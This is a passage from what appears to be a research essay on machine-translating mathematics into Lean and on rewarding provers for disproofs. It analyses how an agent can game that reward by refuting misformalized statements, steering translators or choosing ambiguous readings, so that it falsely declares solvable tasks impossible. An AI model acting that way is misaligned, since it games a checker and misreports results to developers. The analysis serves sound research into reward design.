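where *r* is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With *k* = 9 and *r* = 0.391, this is about 2.2, and it can't exceed 2.6 however many similar judges one adds. These tasks didn't involve Lean, but there are signs of the same problem in Zhang and colleagues' data, where Gemini also accepted 98.7% of the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted.

Two judges in *FormalScience* (2026) agreed less closely, with correlations between their verdicts of 0.28 to 0.37. But in over 95% of their disagreements about translations by the two strongest models, the smaller judge rejected the translation and the larger one accepted it. That looks more like a difference in strictness than independent opinions.

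Models also tend to translate an altered problem as its familiar version. Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, changed one number or symbol in competition problems and asked models to translate the altered text. Where the change was in the statement and the result was clear, Gemini 3.1 Pro restored the original version in 73% to 86% of cases. Some specialized translators preserved such changes much more often. When disproofs are rewarded, this error has the opposite effect from the others. If a developer deliberately writes an impossible task, the translator may silently make it possible, leaving an agent that correctly judged the original task impossible with nothing to disprove.

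Missing definitions are another plausible cause, since a judge that sees only the Lean statement has to guess what its terms mean. Zhang and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-5.2 the Mathlib definitions behind 74 translations that the judges had rejected. The definitions made almost no difference, and GPT-5.2 accepted the same 8 of the 16 faithful translations either way. But the test included only rejected translations, so it doesn't show whether definitions would help a judge catch errors it had accepted. Definitions written for a single project may also matter more, because a model can't have learned them from Mathlib.

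Sometimes the source doesn't determine the right translation. One linear algebra textbook has an exercise that doesn't specify whether its vector space is real or complex, and under a convention given earlier in the book it may be either. ProofNet's version covers only the complex case, so it is too weak. Feng and colleagues also removed the informal context and unstated assumptions from 146 items, which left 85 without a definite answer. Astra identified only 28.2% of these 85 as indeterminate. When the researchers stated either reading explicitly, it judged both correctly 96.9% of the time, so its main difficulty was detecting that information was missing.

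Nine of Zhang and colleagues' 227 textbook statements are false as written. Two of these concern the compactness of a product of two spaces and fail if one space is empty and the other isn't compact. Opus 5.5 added the missing assumption that the spaces are nonempty, while GPT-6 Astra translated the text literally. The judge, GPT-5.2, rejected the repaired versions and gave the literal ones 10 out of 10. A filter based on this judge would keep the false statements, which an agent can refute with an empty space.

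### The PrimeNumberTheorem+ lemma

*A small cautionary tale with autoformalization* (Tao, 2026) describes a faulty lemma that went unnoticed in PrimeNumberTheorem+, a collaborative project to formalize the prime number theorem and related results. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, translated an inequality from the project's informal text into Lean. The result compiled and "looked" right, and Terence Tao, one of the mathematicians on the project, did not check it carefully enough. AlphaProof proved it very quickly.

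A contributor then pointed out that the statement used natural-number division in several places, which had turned the term *n*^(3/2) into *n*^1. Tao approved a correction that removed the proof, and opened a new task for the intended inequality. He wrote that an automated prover, unlike a person, may not "notice" that a lemma is suspiciously easy or oddly stated.

Here the faulty statement was provable, but the same mistake can easily make a true inequality false. For instance, *n*√*n* ≤ *n*^(3/2) is true for every natural number *n*, but if Lean evaluates the right-hand side as *n*, the inequality fails at *n* = 4, where the left side is 8. An agent could refute this faulty statement as quickly as AlphaProof proved the earlier one.

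Tao considered the incident a minor delay. He expected the error to surface eventually, when someone tried to use the lemma elsewhere and found it didn't give them what they needed. Contributors would then correct it, as long as the project's final theorems were stated correctly. This argument seems right for a project with a goal. It also applies to disproofs, since everyone who needed a refuted lemma would be blocked and would soon look at its statement.

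No later theorem depends on a stand-alone training task, so once the kernel accepts a disproof and the agent gets its reward, nobody has a reason to look at the statement again.

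## How provers are trained on disproofs

Developers began training provers on disproofs largely to save computing time. Machine translation produces many false statements, and a prover that searches only for proofs uses all its allotted time on each one. If it also searches for disproofs, it can drop false statements early. Each disproof is also a proof of the statement's negation, so the developer can add it to the training data.

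### DeepSeek-Prover's paired search

*DeepSeek-Prover* (Xin, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system of this kind. The team collected 869,659 high-school and undergraduate problems from the web and used a model with 7 billion parameters to translate them into Lean. They then prompted the model to grade each statement on whether it would interest the community, with criteria such as complexity and relevance to current research, and discarded statements with the two lowest of five grades. The grading criteria did not include whether the Lean matched the English. The team also discarded statements with contradictory hypotheses, which they detected by having the model try to prove "False" from the hypotheses.

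These filters left 712,073 statements. Xin and colleagues observed that at least 20% of them were still incorrect translations, which would be more than 140,000. By "incorrect" they seem to mean false, since they were explaining why proof searches wasted so much time. The figure would therefore exclude translations that were true but unfaithful. Current translators are much better, so it is mainly of historical interest.

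For each statement, the prover searched for a proof and a disproof at the same time, with a limit of *k* attempts for each search. Both searches stopped as soon as either succeeded. This doubles the number of attempts for every true statement, so it saves attempts overall only if enough statements are false. Suppose that 20% are false and that finding a proof or a disproof takes *t* attempts on average. Searching only for proofs takes 0.8*t* + 0.2*k* attempts per statement, and the paired search takes 2*t*. The paired search then takes fewer attempts if *k* is more than 6*t*, which seems likely when the limit is high and most successes come early.

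The team trained the model on all the accepted proofs and disproofs, used the improved model to translate and prove again, and repeated this until the gains became small. This produced 8 million statements with proofs. They describe the disproofs as a form of data augmentation that works even when the translation was wrong.

Xin and colleagues write the two targets of this search as Γ ⊢ P and Γ ⊢ ¬P, where Γ is the list of hypotheses, P is the conclusion and ⊢ means that the right side follows from the left. The second target is too strong to be the negation of the first because it negates only the conclusion.

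One of the paper's own examples illustrates the problem. After describing a translation with contradictory hypotheses, Xin and colleagues propose this correction:

```lean
example (a b c : ℝ) (h₀ : a ≠ 0 ∧ b ≠ 0 ∧ c ≠ 0) :
    let D := Matrix.det ![![a, b, c], ![1, 4, 9], ![3, 1, 2]]
    D ^ 2 = 154
```

The determinant *D* is −*a* + 25*b* − 11*c*. When *a* = *b* = *c* = 1, *D*² is 169, not 154, so the corrected statement is false. The paired search can't disprove it, because it would have to prove that *D*² is never 154 for nonzero *a*, *b* and *c*. That is also false, since *D*² is 154 when *b* = *c* = 1 and *a* = 14 − √154. Both searches would therefore run to their limit. If the paired search used the exact negation, the example *a* = *b* = *c* = 1 would be enough to prove it.

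The paired search could drop a false statement only if its conclusion failed in every case the hypotheses allowed. It wasted computing time on other false statements but added nothing incorrect to the training data, because Lean had checked every proof.

Xin and colleagues also write that a proof of one target shows that the other is unprovable, but this is wrong when the statement is vacuous. The filter catches such a statement only if the model derives "False".

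Later provers have also trained on negations. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025) uses a language model to judge newly generated statements, discards those the model considers incorrect, and adds their negations to the dataset.

### AlphaProof's random assignments

AlphaProof used the exact negation at a much larger scale. Hubert and colleagues trained it mainly on their 80 million translations, about 80 for each source problem. Lean experts judged the translator correct on 60% of 50 IMO problems and 64% of 50 Putnam problems, even though voting and automatic checks helped select each translation. It was correct on only a third of the IMO combinatorics problems. The developers kept many different translations of each problem in the training set so that at least one was more likely to be correct.

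A program called the matchmaker picked a statement, decided at random whether the task was to prove or disprove it, and set a search budget. It then sent the task to one of many copies of the prover. Hubert and colleagues list the matchmaker's settings in their supplementary information.

| Setting | Value | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Disprove rate | 50% | Share of tasks that are attempts at disproof |
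| Weight "interesting" | 1.0 | Statements with fewer than 8 attempts, or with mixed results |
| Weight "undecided" | 0.1 | Statements still unsolved after 8 attempts |
| Weight "fully proved" | 0.001 | Statements proved 12 times in a row |
| Weight "disproved" | 0.0 | Statements with an accepted disproof |
| Search budget | 250 to 16,000 simulations | Grows by 17% for each recent failure |

Nobody knew in advance which statements were false, so the matchmaker divided the effort evenly between proving and disproving. The disprove rate is therefore not an estimate of how many statements were false, and true statements also received attempts at disproof that could not succeed. With an even split, an easy disproof is unlikely to go unnoticed for long, since the chance that a statement's first eight tasks are all attempts to prove it is 1 in 256.

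A statement's weight determines how often the matchmaker picks it. An accepted disproof sets the weight to 0.0, so the matchmaker never picks that statement again. This makes sense because no proof of it can exist. A true statement keeps its priority until the prover has proved it 12 times in a row, and it can still return occasionally after that. The prover can therefore practice a true statement many times but normally disproves a false one only once.

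That limits how much one misformalization can influence training. It is less effective against errors the translator repeats, because the matchmaker treats the 80 or so translations of a problem as separate statements. If half of them used natural-number division by mistake, the prover might find much the same disproof 40 times.

To set up a disproof, AlphaProof moves all the hypotheses back into the statement and then negates it. In the determinant example, the target would be that some nonzero *a*, *b* and *c* give a *D*² other than 154. To negate the statement, AlphaProof uses a private axiom that lets it replace any goal with its negation. This axiom is unsound, since applying it to the goal "False" would prove "False". But every finished proof or disproof has to pass a separate run of Lean that allows only the three standard axioms, so the private axiom can't remain in it.

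The prover learned from proofs and disproofs in the same way. Ninety percent of each training batch came from the prover's own successful searches, and the rest came from human proofs in Mathlib. At each step, the network learned to predict the tactic that had worked and how much of the proof remained.

AlphaProof's ability to disprove statements was useful at the 2024 IMO, where several problems asked for an answer as well as a proof. Gemini generated hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. Human experts had written the formal statements, so a disproof was good evidence against a candidate.

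*Aristotle* (2025), the paper on Harmonic's prover of the same name, describes a different arrangement, in which the search itself can attempt disproofs. At any goal, the search can spend part of its budget trying to prove the goal's negation, and if it succeeds, it can abandon that branch. Disproved goals also help train the part of the model that estimates which goals are worth pursuing.

### Making false statements on purpose

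Li and colleagues avoided translation in their training data by removing hypotheses from proved theorems, which gave them about 575,000 candidate problems. Some of these theorems still hold without the removed hypothesis, so they have no counterexample.

Two small models work in sequence. One, based on Qwen3 8B, proposes a counterexample in ordinary language. The other, based on DeepSeek-Prover-V2 7B, writes the Lean proof. If only a complete disproof earned a reward, most early attempts would earn nothing, so Li and colleagues added an easier target. Because the original theorem is true, any counterexample must violate the hypothesis that they removed, and an attempt that proves this much gets partial credit. The reward is

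*r* = α*r*₁ + (1 − α)*r*₂.

Here *r*₁ is 1 if Lean accepts the proof that the object is a counterexample, *r*₂ is 1 if Lean accepts a proof that the object violates the removed hypothesis, and each is 0 otherwise. Li and colleagues set α to 0.8.

For example, the theorem that *x*² > 4 for every real number *x* > 2 becomes false without the hypothesis *x* > 2. An attempt that proposes *x* = 1 can earn the full reward of 1, because that value violates both the removed hypothesis and the conclusion. An attempt that proposes *x* = −3 can earn only 0.2, because that value violates the removed hypothesis but its square is 9. The reward then becomes the attempt's weight in the next round of training.

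On 3,000 held-out problems, the models trained with both rewards solved about 49% in one attempt and 54% within nine attempts. With α set to 1, which removes the partial credit, the figures were 43% and 47%. Training seemed to stop helping after about half of the data, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that many of the generated problems were redundant.

Most of the improvement came from training the model that writes the proofs. With both models untrained, the pair solved 26.2% of the held-out problems in one attempt. Training only the proposer raised this to 30.9%, and training only the proof writer raised it to 47.2%. The proof writer often tries its own object instead of the proposed one. If its own object works, the proposer can get credit for a guess the proof never used, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the rewards inaccurate.

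They also tested the trained pair on three new sets of problems. The first comes from textbooks of counterexamples. The second contains intermediate steps that another system produced while trying to prove theorems, and the third contains unprovable statements produced by automatically translating correct theorems. The table shows how many problems the trained pair and the best competing model solved.

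| Test set | Problems | Best competitor, 1 attempt | Trained pair, 1 attempt | Best competitor, 9 attempts | Trained pair, 9 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook counterexamples | 1,058 | 127 | 222 | 224 | 302 |
| Proof steps | about 3,000 | 144 | 213 | 234 | 295 |
| Autoformalized statements | about 3,000 | 111 | 174 | 249 | 313 |

Li and colleagues report counts instead of percentages because the sets contain inaccuracies, so nobody knows how many of the problems are solvable. The counts would also mean less if these problems had unnegated conclusions, as the paper's worked example originally did.

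On the autoformalized statements, 174 disproofs is a clear improvement on 111 but still only about 6% of the set, and nine attempts raise the share to about 10%. Even a prover trained specifically to refute statements failed to refute most of these faulty translations, so a developer can't treat a failed attempt at disproof as evidence that a translation is faithful.

### Rewarding skill and rewarding a verdict

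Hubert and colleagues justify training on unchecked translations by arguing that even a statement that doesn't match its source is a valid formal problem, so AlphaProof gets useful practice from trying to prove or disprove it.

This is right if the reward is for skill at proving. A developer who wants a model that can settle Lean statements should reward it for settling the Lean statement it received, which is what the kernel checks. The statement doesn't also need to express an English problem. A prover can learn from a theorem that nobody meant to state, just as a chess student can learn from a position that never occurred in a real game.

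AlphaProof's results support the argument. It trained mostly on machine translations, then trained further on variants of each test problem. It solved 58.3% of a set of past IMO problems and 56.1% of a set of Putnam problems, all of which people had formalized. But Hubert and colleagues didn't compare this with training on an equally large set of faithful statements, which would be very hard to obtain. So the results show that the prover became strong despite unfaithful statements, but they don't show whether those statements were as useful as faithful ones.

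Some statements seem to make better exercises than others. Xin and colleagues trained one model on proofs of highly graded statements and another on the same amount of data from poorly graded ones. The first solved 42.6% of the miniF2F test problems and the second 38.1%. The grades measured interest rather than faithfulness, but a misformalization that fails at *n* = 0 is probably uninteresting too. When Harmonic's dataset includes an informal proof, a judge predicts whether the formal proof is faithful to it, and the developers filter out the proofs judged unfaithful.

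The argument fails when someone treats a disproof of the formal statement as a disproof of the intended problem. Suppose the Lean version of "*n*² + *n* + 41 is prime for every natural number *n* below 40" omits "below 40". A prover like AlphaProof correctly learns that 40 is a counterexample to the Lean statement. But an agent that reads the English task and earns a reward for submitting the same disproof as evidence that the task is impossible learns to call a solvable task impossible.

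When AlphaProof trains on many translations of a problem, it might prove one and disprove another. These results don't conflict if the translations serve only as exercises, because the translations are different statements. But if a developer used the results to label the source problem, it would be labeled both solved and impossible.

AlphaProof's training also doesn't teach the prover when to declare a task impossible. The matchmaker assigns the prover either a proof or a disproof to find, so it is never given the English problem and never decides whether to give up on it. An agent that has to make this decision needs examples in which "impossible" is the right answer to the task its author intended. A disproof of an unchecked translation can help teach an agent to write disproofs, but it doesn't provide such an example.

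The same disproof can still be useful as evidence about the translation. For example, *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes a short disproof that revealed a missing hypothesis in a formal version of the Poincaré conjecture.

A developer could train a prover only for skill and later give it to an agent as a tool for certifying impossibility. The agent would then depend on faithful translations even though the prover's training did not. Improving the prover could lead the agent to report more false impossibilities, because a stronger prover can refute more misformalizations. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, the proof writer that Li and colleagues started from, solved 69 of their unprovable translations in one attempt, while their trained pair solved 174. The source theorems were all correct. If the solutions are genuine disproofs, an agent that reported a theorem as impossible whenever its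 translation was refuted would therefore make 105 more mistakes with the trained pair than with DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

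## What share of rewarded disproofs are false verdicts

A stronger prover refutes more misformalizations, but also more tasks that really are impossible. How far a developer can trust an accepted disproof depends on how many disproofs of each kind the agent submits, and five quantities determine those numbers.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *q* | Share of tasks that are impossible | 2% or 20% |
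| *a* | Chance that an impossible task has a false formal statement | 0.95 |
| *e* | Chance that a possible task has a false formal statement | 0.033 |
| *d*₁ | Chance that the agent finds the disproof if the task is impossible | 0.5 |
| *d*₂ | Chance that the agent finds the disproof if the task is possible | 0.9 |

Here *e* covers only false statements, not every unfaithful one. A share *q·a·d*₁ of all tasks ends in a disproof and a correct verdict, and a share (1 − *q*)·*e·d*₂ ends in a disproof and a false impossibility verdict. The probability that a rewarded disproof reflects a truly impossible task is therefore

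*q·a·d*₁ / (*q·a·d*₁ + (1 − *q*)·*e·d*₂).

With 10,000 tasks, the example works out like this:

| | *q* = 2% | *q* = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | 200 | 2,000 |
| Those with a false formal statement | 190 | 1,900 |
| **Correct verdicts rewarded** | 95 | 950 |
| Possible tasks | 9,800 | 8,000 |
| Those with a false formal statement | 323 | 264 |
| **False verdicts rewarded** | 291 | 238 |
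| Share of rewarded disproofs that are correct verdicts | 25% | 80% |

Both columns use the same agent, translator and kernel, and differ only in the mix of tasks. Correct and false verdicts are equally common when about 6% of the tasks are impossible.

It can be easier to think in odds. The ratio of correct to false verdicts is

*q*/(1 − *q*) × *a*/*e* × *d*₁/*d*₂.

In the example, the last two factors multiply to 16, so an accepted disproof makes the odds of impossibility 16 times higher. That is strong evidence, but at *q* = 2% the odds start at 1 to 49. At that *q*, with the other inputs unchanged, *e* would have to fall to about one in 1,800 for 95% of the rewarded disproofs to be correct.

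### How realistic the inputs are

These inputs are illustrative. Only *e* is based on data, and only loosely. In miniF2F, 16 of the 488 statements (3.3%) are unprovable, but some of the 16 could be undecidable, in which case they cannot be refuted either. If only half of the 16 were false, the share of correct verdicts at *q* = 2% would be about 40% instead of 25%. Most of them probably are false, because statements this elementary are rarely undecidable.

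A prover may also fail to refute a false statement because it is too weak. *FaithformBench* (2026), a benchmark for automatic translation, gives a prover each statement and its negation and records the result as proved, refuted or inconclusive. Inconclusive results therefore don't help estimate *e*.

The formula also slightly overstates how reliable rewarded disproofs are, because it counts a verdict as correct whenever the task is impossible, even if the agent refuted a mistranslation and was right by luck.

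*q* depends on where the tasks come from. It is close to zero for contest problems and higher for open ones. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) reports an estimate that 10% to 40% of the problems are unsolvable in FrontierMath: Open Problems, a benchmark that asks for mathematical objects nobody has yet found. For those values of *q*, and with the other inputs from the example, 64% to 91% of disproofs would be correct verdicts.

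Experience with open problems has been worse. When the maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* inspect the proofs and disproofs that AI provers find in their collection, they mostly discover misformalizations. Moalla and colleagues ran their agent on 236 statements from the collection marked as open. It settled eight of the problems, all by proving them, and also produced several short disproofs that only exposed faulty statements. None refuted an intended conjecture, although some of the 236 conjectures are presumably false. One explanation is that *d*₁ is far below *d*₂ for problems this hard.

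### Shallow slips and deep counterexamples

A translation error often makes a statement fail in a trivial case. *Ax-Prover* (2025), a paper on a proving agent, includes a machine-translated statement about four different primes. It appears to come from a contest problem in which the digits 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 9 are each used once to form four two-digit primes, such as 23, 47, 59 and 61. The sum is always 190. The Lean version instead requires each prime to be one of those eight digits. Only 2, 3, 5 and 7 qualify, and they add up to 17, so the agent could prove the negation.

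Real counterexamples can be much harder to find. Adamczewski tested models on 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public catalog of number sequences. One conjecture, which Zhi-Wei Sun proposed in 2013, gives an upper bound for every term of a sequence. A model found that term 550,172 violates the bound, and finding and verifying this counterexample cost $56.

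*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a harder case. Erdős Problem 1, from 1931, concerns sets of *n* positive whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums, such as 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 2^(*n* − 1). The conjecture was that the largest number in such a set is at least some fixed fraction of 2^*n*. GPT-6 Astra disproved it in two of four attempts. The successful attempts cost $405 and $1,384 and took 27 and 84 hours. Four other models, with $300 for each problem, settled none of the 68 conjectures in the benchmark.

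Adamczewski expects misformalizations to be easier to resolve than correctly formalized conjectures. These cases support this, but *d*₂ isn't always higher than *d*₁. AlphaProof refuted none of the four unprovable statements in the *Formal Conjectures* audit. Li and colleagues' trained pair refuted 21% of the textbook problems in one attempt but 6% of the unprovable translations, though the models may have seen the textbook examples in training.

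Disproving a statement that lacks a hypothesis can also require an exotic counterexample. *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026) describes an AI-led project in mathematical physics that sent 220 statements to Harmonic's prover Aristotle. Aristotle proved 111 and disproved 28, with a median time of 9 minutes for proofs and 29 minutes for disproofs. Some statements lacked a measurability condition, and some failed only for pathological objects such as Vitali sets, which are too irregular to have a length. An agent that tried only small numbers would not have found these counterexamples.

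If *d*₁ and *d*₂ are equal, they cancel out of the formula, and the share of correct verdicts at *q* = 2% is 37%. The main problem in the example is therefore that possible tasks are so common, rather than the gap between *d*₁ and *d*₂.

### What better proving ability does

A better prover raises both chances, and the share of false verdicts depends on which rises faster. This table uses *q* = 2% and the same *a* and *e* as before.

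| Prover | *d*₁ | *d*₂ | Correct verdicts | False verdicts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.05 | 0.6 | 10 | 194 | 5% |
| Better at slips only | 0.05 | 0.9 | 10 | 291 | 3% |
| The example | 0.5 | 0.9 | 95 | 291 | 25% |
| Strong | 0.8 | 0.95 | 152 | 307 | 33% |
| Perfect | 1 | 1 | 190 | 323 | 37% |

An improvement that helps only with easy disproofs lowers the share of rewarded disproofs that are correct. Once the prover refutes nearly every faulty statement, further progress mostly adds correct verdicts, so that share rises. But it can't rise above 37% here, because even a perfect prover would refute all 323 faulty statements. Improving the prover never reduces the number of false verdicts; only better statements or a different mix of tasks can.

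Progress on the hard cases may also be slow. In Adamczewski's tests, spending ten times as much on a conjecture raised the share settled, by proof or disproof, by roughly ten percentage points. Trying again doesn't help much either, since success seems to depend more on the problem than on luck. Adamczewski and Bloom report that Astra disproved one Erdős conjecture in all six attempts but failed in all 172 attempts at 56 others.

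### Who writes the statement

The value of *e* depends on who writes the formal statement and whether the agent can influence it.

| Writer | What keeps *e* low | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| People who prepare a fixed set | Reviewers can check each statement once | A surviving error can earn a reward in every run |
| A separate translator | The translator's accuracy | Errors cluster in hard or ambiguous tasks |
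| The agent | Nothing, unless someone else checks | The agent can pick a false version |

A fixed set of formal statements can contain errors even when experts write it. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) contains 50 statements from a leading journal, which people formalized and reviewed by hand. AI models then audited the set and found formalization mistakes in 11 statements. In seven others, they found that the original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. Literal translations of those seven, 14% of the set, would be refutable. The team fixed all the errors before releasing the set and has found none since, so every agent that later uses the set benefits from the corrections.

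A separate translator writes a new statement for each task, so it continues to introduce errors. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) screens translations with a test that relies on each problem having a single correct answer. The test flagged 1.8% of problems translated by GPT-5.6 Sol and 5.4% of statements from three smaller open-weight translators. These figures don't estimate *e*, because a flagged statement can be unfaithful without being false. But unfaithful statements were more common in harder competitions, so a single average *e* probably understates the risk on hard tasks. The agent is also less likely to find a proof on those tasks, and without one it can earn a reward only through a disproof.

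The developer can still guard against some translation errors. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) had Gemini translate the 492 OEIS conjectures. Their agent, AlphaProof Nexus, first had to prove that the formal definition of each sequence produced the correct first few terms. This catches a wrong definition of the sequence but not a mistake in translating the conjecture about it.

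The risk is greatest when the agent writes the statement itself. Without an outside check, it could translate every task as 0 = 1 and refute that. Both *a* and *e* would then be 1, and every task would end in a disproof. The share of correct verdicts would equal *q*, so a disproof would provide no information.

### Choosing among several translations

An agent doesn't have to cheat so openly. Suppose it can request *k* honest translations of a task and submit a disproof of any one of them. If each translation of a possible task has a chance *e* of being false, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is false is

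1 − (1 − *e*)^*k*.

| Translations (*k*) | Chance that at least one is false |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3% |
| 4 | 13% |
| 16 | 42% |
| 64 | 88% |

An agent given several translations of a task can find the false one by trying to refute each in turn. With 16 translations and *q* = 2%, it could collect about 3,660 rewards for false verdicts. Even if it also refuted all 200 impossible tasks, only 5% of its rewarded disproofs would be correct verdicts. At *q* = 20%, 40% would be correct, compared with 80% when the agent gets one translation.

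Independence is a strong assumption, and for ordinary sampling it overstates the danger, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes and some problems are false as written. Of the false textbook statements that Zhang and colleagues list, one makes a claim about any proper normal subgroup of a group but overlooks the trivial subgroup, which contains only the identity element. Another states van Kampen's theorem, a standard result in topology, without a required condition on triple intersections. An agent can refute such statements with its first translation, so 15 more translations make no difference.

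If half of the 3.3% comes from tasks that the translator always gets wrong, and the rest is spread evenly over the other tasks, the chance of at least one false statement among 16 is about 25%. If all of the 3.3% came from tasks that the translator always gets wrong, the chance would stay at 3.3% for any *k*. So for a translator with this average error rate, the chance for 16 samples lies between 3.3% and 42%. At 25%, with *q* = 2%, at most 8% of the rewarded disproofs would be correct verdicts.

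But the share could exceed 42% if the agent can steer the translator, for example by asking for natural numbers instead of integers, or for a different reading of an ambiguous word. Erdős Problem 741 shows how much a reading can matter. Part of it concerns a set *A* for which the sums of two elements have positive density, meaning roughly that they make up a positive share of the whole numbers. It asks whether *A* can always be split into two parts whose own sums each have positive density.

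The problem's original wording didn't specify which kind of density it meant. Ordinary density exists only if the share settles to a limit as you count further, while upper density is the highest level the share keeps approaching. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, AlphaProof Nexus disproved the claim for ordinary density and proved it for upper density. Tsoukalas and colleagues report that the wording was changed to "upper density" after the agent's first result. An agent free to choose the reading could have earned a reward either for solving the problem or for calling it impossible.

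## What reinforcement learning does with a reward for disproofs

The share of false verdicts depends partly on how often an agent tries to refute the statement it receives, which training changes. Suppose an accepted proof earns 1, an accepted disproof earns *r*, and everything else earns nothing. If the formal statement is true, a sound checker never accepts a disproof, so trying to refute it earns nothing. If the task is possible but its formal statement is false, no proof exists, and a disproof is the only way to earn a reward. The incentive to give false impossibility verdicts therefore comes from faulty statements and from any influence the agent has over the statement.

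Rewarding machine-checked disproofs is much better than rewarding the bare claim "this is impossible", which an agent could make on every hard task. But when the Lean statement is faulty, the reward discourages the most useful response, which is to report the fault. Suppose a model answers such a task eight times under GRPO. In six answers it reports that the Lean statement doesn't match the English, and in two it submits a disproof. Each disproof earns *r* and the reports earn nothing, so the average reward is *r*/4. The disproofs score 3*r*/4 above the average and the reports score *r*/4 below it, so training makes disproofs more likely and reports less likely.

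### When it pays to look for translation errors

An agent with limited time has to decide whether to spend it on a proof or a disproof. Suppose every task is possible, a share *e* of the formal statements is false, and the agent refutes a false statement with probability *d*₂. If it proves a true statement with probability *s*, then trying for a proof earns (1 − *e*)*s* on average and trying for a disproof earns *e·d*₂·*r*. The disproof is the better bet when

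*s* < *e·d*₂·*r* / (1 − *e*).

The table gives this cutoff for *d*₂ = 0.9.

| Share of false statements (*e*) | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| 3.3% | 1.5% | 3.1% | 9.2% |
| 10% | 5% | 10% | 30% |

With *r* = 1 and 3.3% of statements false, an agent earns more by looking for a disproof on any task where its chance of proving a true statement is below 3.1%. All the tasks are possible, so every reward it earns this way is for a false verdict. Translation errors are more common in hard problems, which raises the cutoff on the tasks where *s* is lowest.

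In practice the agent doesn't always have to choose between looking for a disproof and looking for a proof, because it can quickly try *n* = 0 and *n* = 1 first. Mathematicians do this with new conjectures, and it is a good habit for a prover. It becomes harmful when the agent disproves the formal statement this way and then reports that the English task is impossible.

Hard but true statements do little to discourage attempts at disproof. If none of the model's eight answers proves such a statement, they all receive zero reward and the group provides no training signal for GRPO. But each faulty statement that the model sometimes refutes makes disproofs more likely.

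### Innocent and deliberate disproofs

An agent can refute a faulty Lean statement without knowing it is faulty. It might try some cases, find that *n* = 0 fails, and submit the disproof without comparing the Lean with the English. Another agent might read the English, recognize that the task is possible, look for a place where the Lean differs in meaning, and use the difference to refute the statement. If both submit the same file, they earn the same reward. Their scores on a test set could also be identical, because neither can refute a faithful statement of a true claim.

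The difference should be easier to see when the agents have more freedom. If they can request another translation or choose between two readings of a word, the deliberate agent will use that freedom to get a false statement. A developer could also ask each agent, in ordinary language, whether the English task is possible. The innocent agent might wrongly answer "no". If the deliberate agent answers "yes" after submitting a disproof as evidence of impossibility, its two answers conflict.

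A reward for disproofs could produce an agent that deliberately searches for translation errors or one that doesn't, since GRPO reinforces whatever led to an accepted disproof. Deliberate searching seems likely to earn a lot of reward, because machine translators repeat a few errors, such as misusing natural-number division, across many problems.

No published experiment seems to have trained an agent on disproofs of misformalized tasks and measured how often it wrongly calls a task impossible. The claim that such training would make this error more common is therefore an inference from the payoffs and from experiments with related rewards. Li and colleagues ran the closest experiment, but their false statements are altered theorems, so there is no English task that a disproof could misrepresent.

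They warn of a "low-difficulty trap", in which their prover drifts toward the shorter proofs that earn only partial credit, and they recommend giving those proofs less weight. A prover rewarded for disproofs might similarly drift toward faulty statements, many of which have very short disproofs.

Thomas Zhu suspects that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 learned to exploit faulty miniF2F statements during reinforcement learning, which would support the same conclusion. But nobody seems to have tested this by comparing the model before and after training.

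### Bluffing and certified refutation

Bottman and Oblomkov used two main tasks to study when reinforcement learning teaches a model to give an honest negative verdict with a certificate, and when it teaches an easy positive verdict instead.

One task uses Datalog, a simple logic language. The model receives facts, rules and a goal, and must decide whether the goal follows. In a small example, the facts are *p*1 and *p*2. One rule derives *p*3 from *p*1 and *p*2, and another derives the goal *p*4 from *p*3, so the goal follows. If the second rule requires *p*6 instead of *p*3, the goal no longer follows, because nothing produces *p*6. The certificate for "underivable" is then the complete list of what follows: *p*1, *p*2 and *p*3.

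In the other task, the model decides whether a short Python function is correct. A buggy function might compute a term of an arithmetic progression with *n* − 2 instead of *n* − 1. For the fifth term of a progression that starts at 1 and rises by 2, the correct function returns 9 and the buggy one returns 7. A program confirms that this input is a valid counterexample by running both functions on it.

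The rewards were as follows.

| Answer | Datalog | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Positive verdict with a valid proof | 1 | Not available |
| Positive verdict without a proof | *b* = 0.6 | *b* = 0.3 |
| Negative verdict with a valid certificate | *r* | *r* |
| Negative verdict with an invalid certificate | 0 | 0 |

The reward *b* is deliberate. In real software, a developer can reward the claim "this program is correct" only by running tests, so a model always earns that reward when it calls a buggy program correct and the program passes them. It earns a reward for a counterexample only if the counterexample works.

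### The condition for honesty to rise

Let *p* be the model's chance of producing a valid certificate when it attempts one, and *r* the reward for a valid certificate. On a buggy program, a bluff earns *b* and an attempt at a counterexample earns *pr* on average. If *k* of the *n* answers in a GRPO group are bluffs, each attempt scores on average (*k*/*n*)(*pr* − *b*) above the group's mean, so training favors attempts when *pr* exceeds *b*. For the easier Datalog task, *p* started at 0.77, so *r* had to exceed about 0.78 for training to favor attempts at the start.

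This comparison leaves out the correct programs, on which "correct" is the right answer. Training reinforces that answer there, and the change spills over to buggy programs. Bottman and Oblomkov include this effect in a fuller condition. To a first approximation, a training step makes the model more honest on the buggy programs exactly when

*p̃r*/*b* > 1 + κ, where κ = *s′W*ₒ*c* / (*W*ₜ*b*).

| Symbol | Meaning |
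|---|---|
| *p̃* | The success rate *p*, weighted toward buggy programs that still get both verdicts |
| *W*ₜ, *W*ₒ | How undecided the model is on buggy programs and on correct ones |
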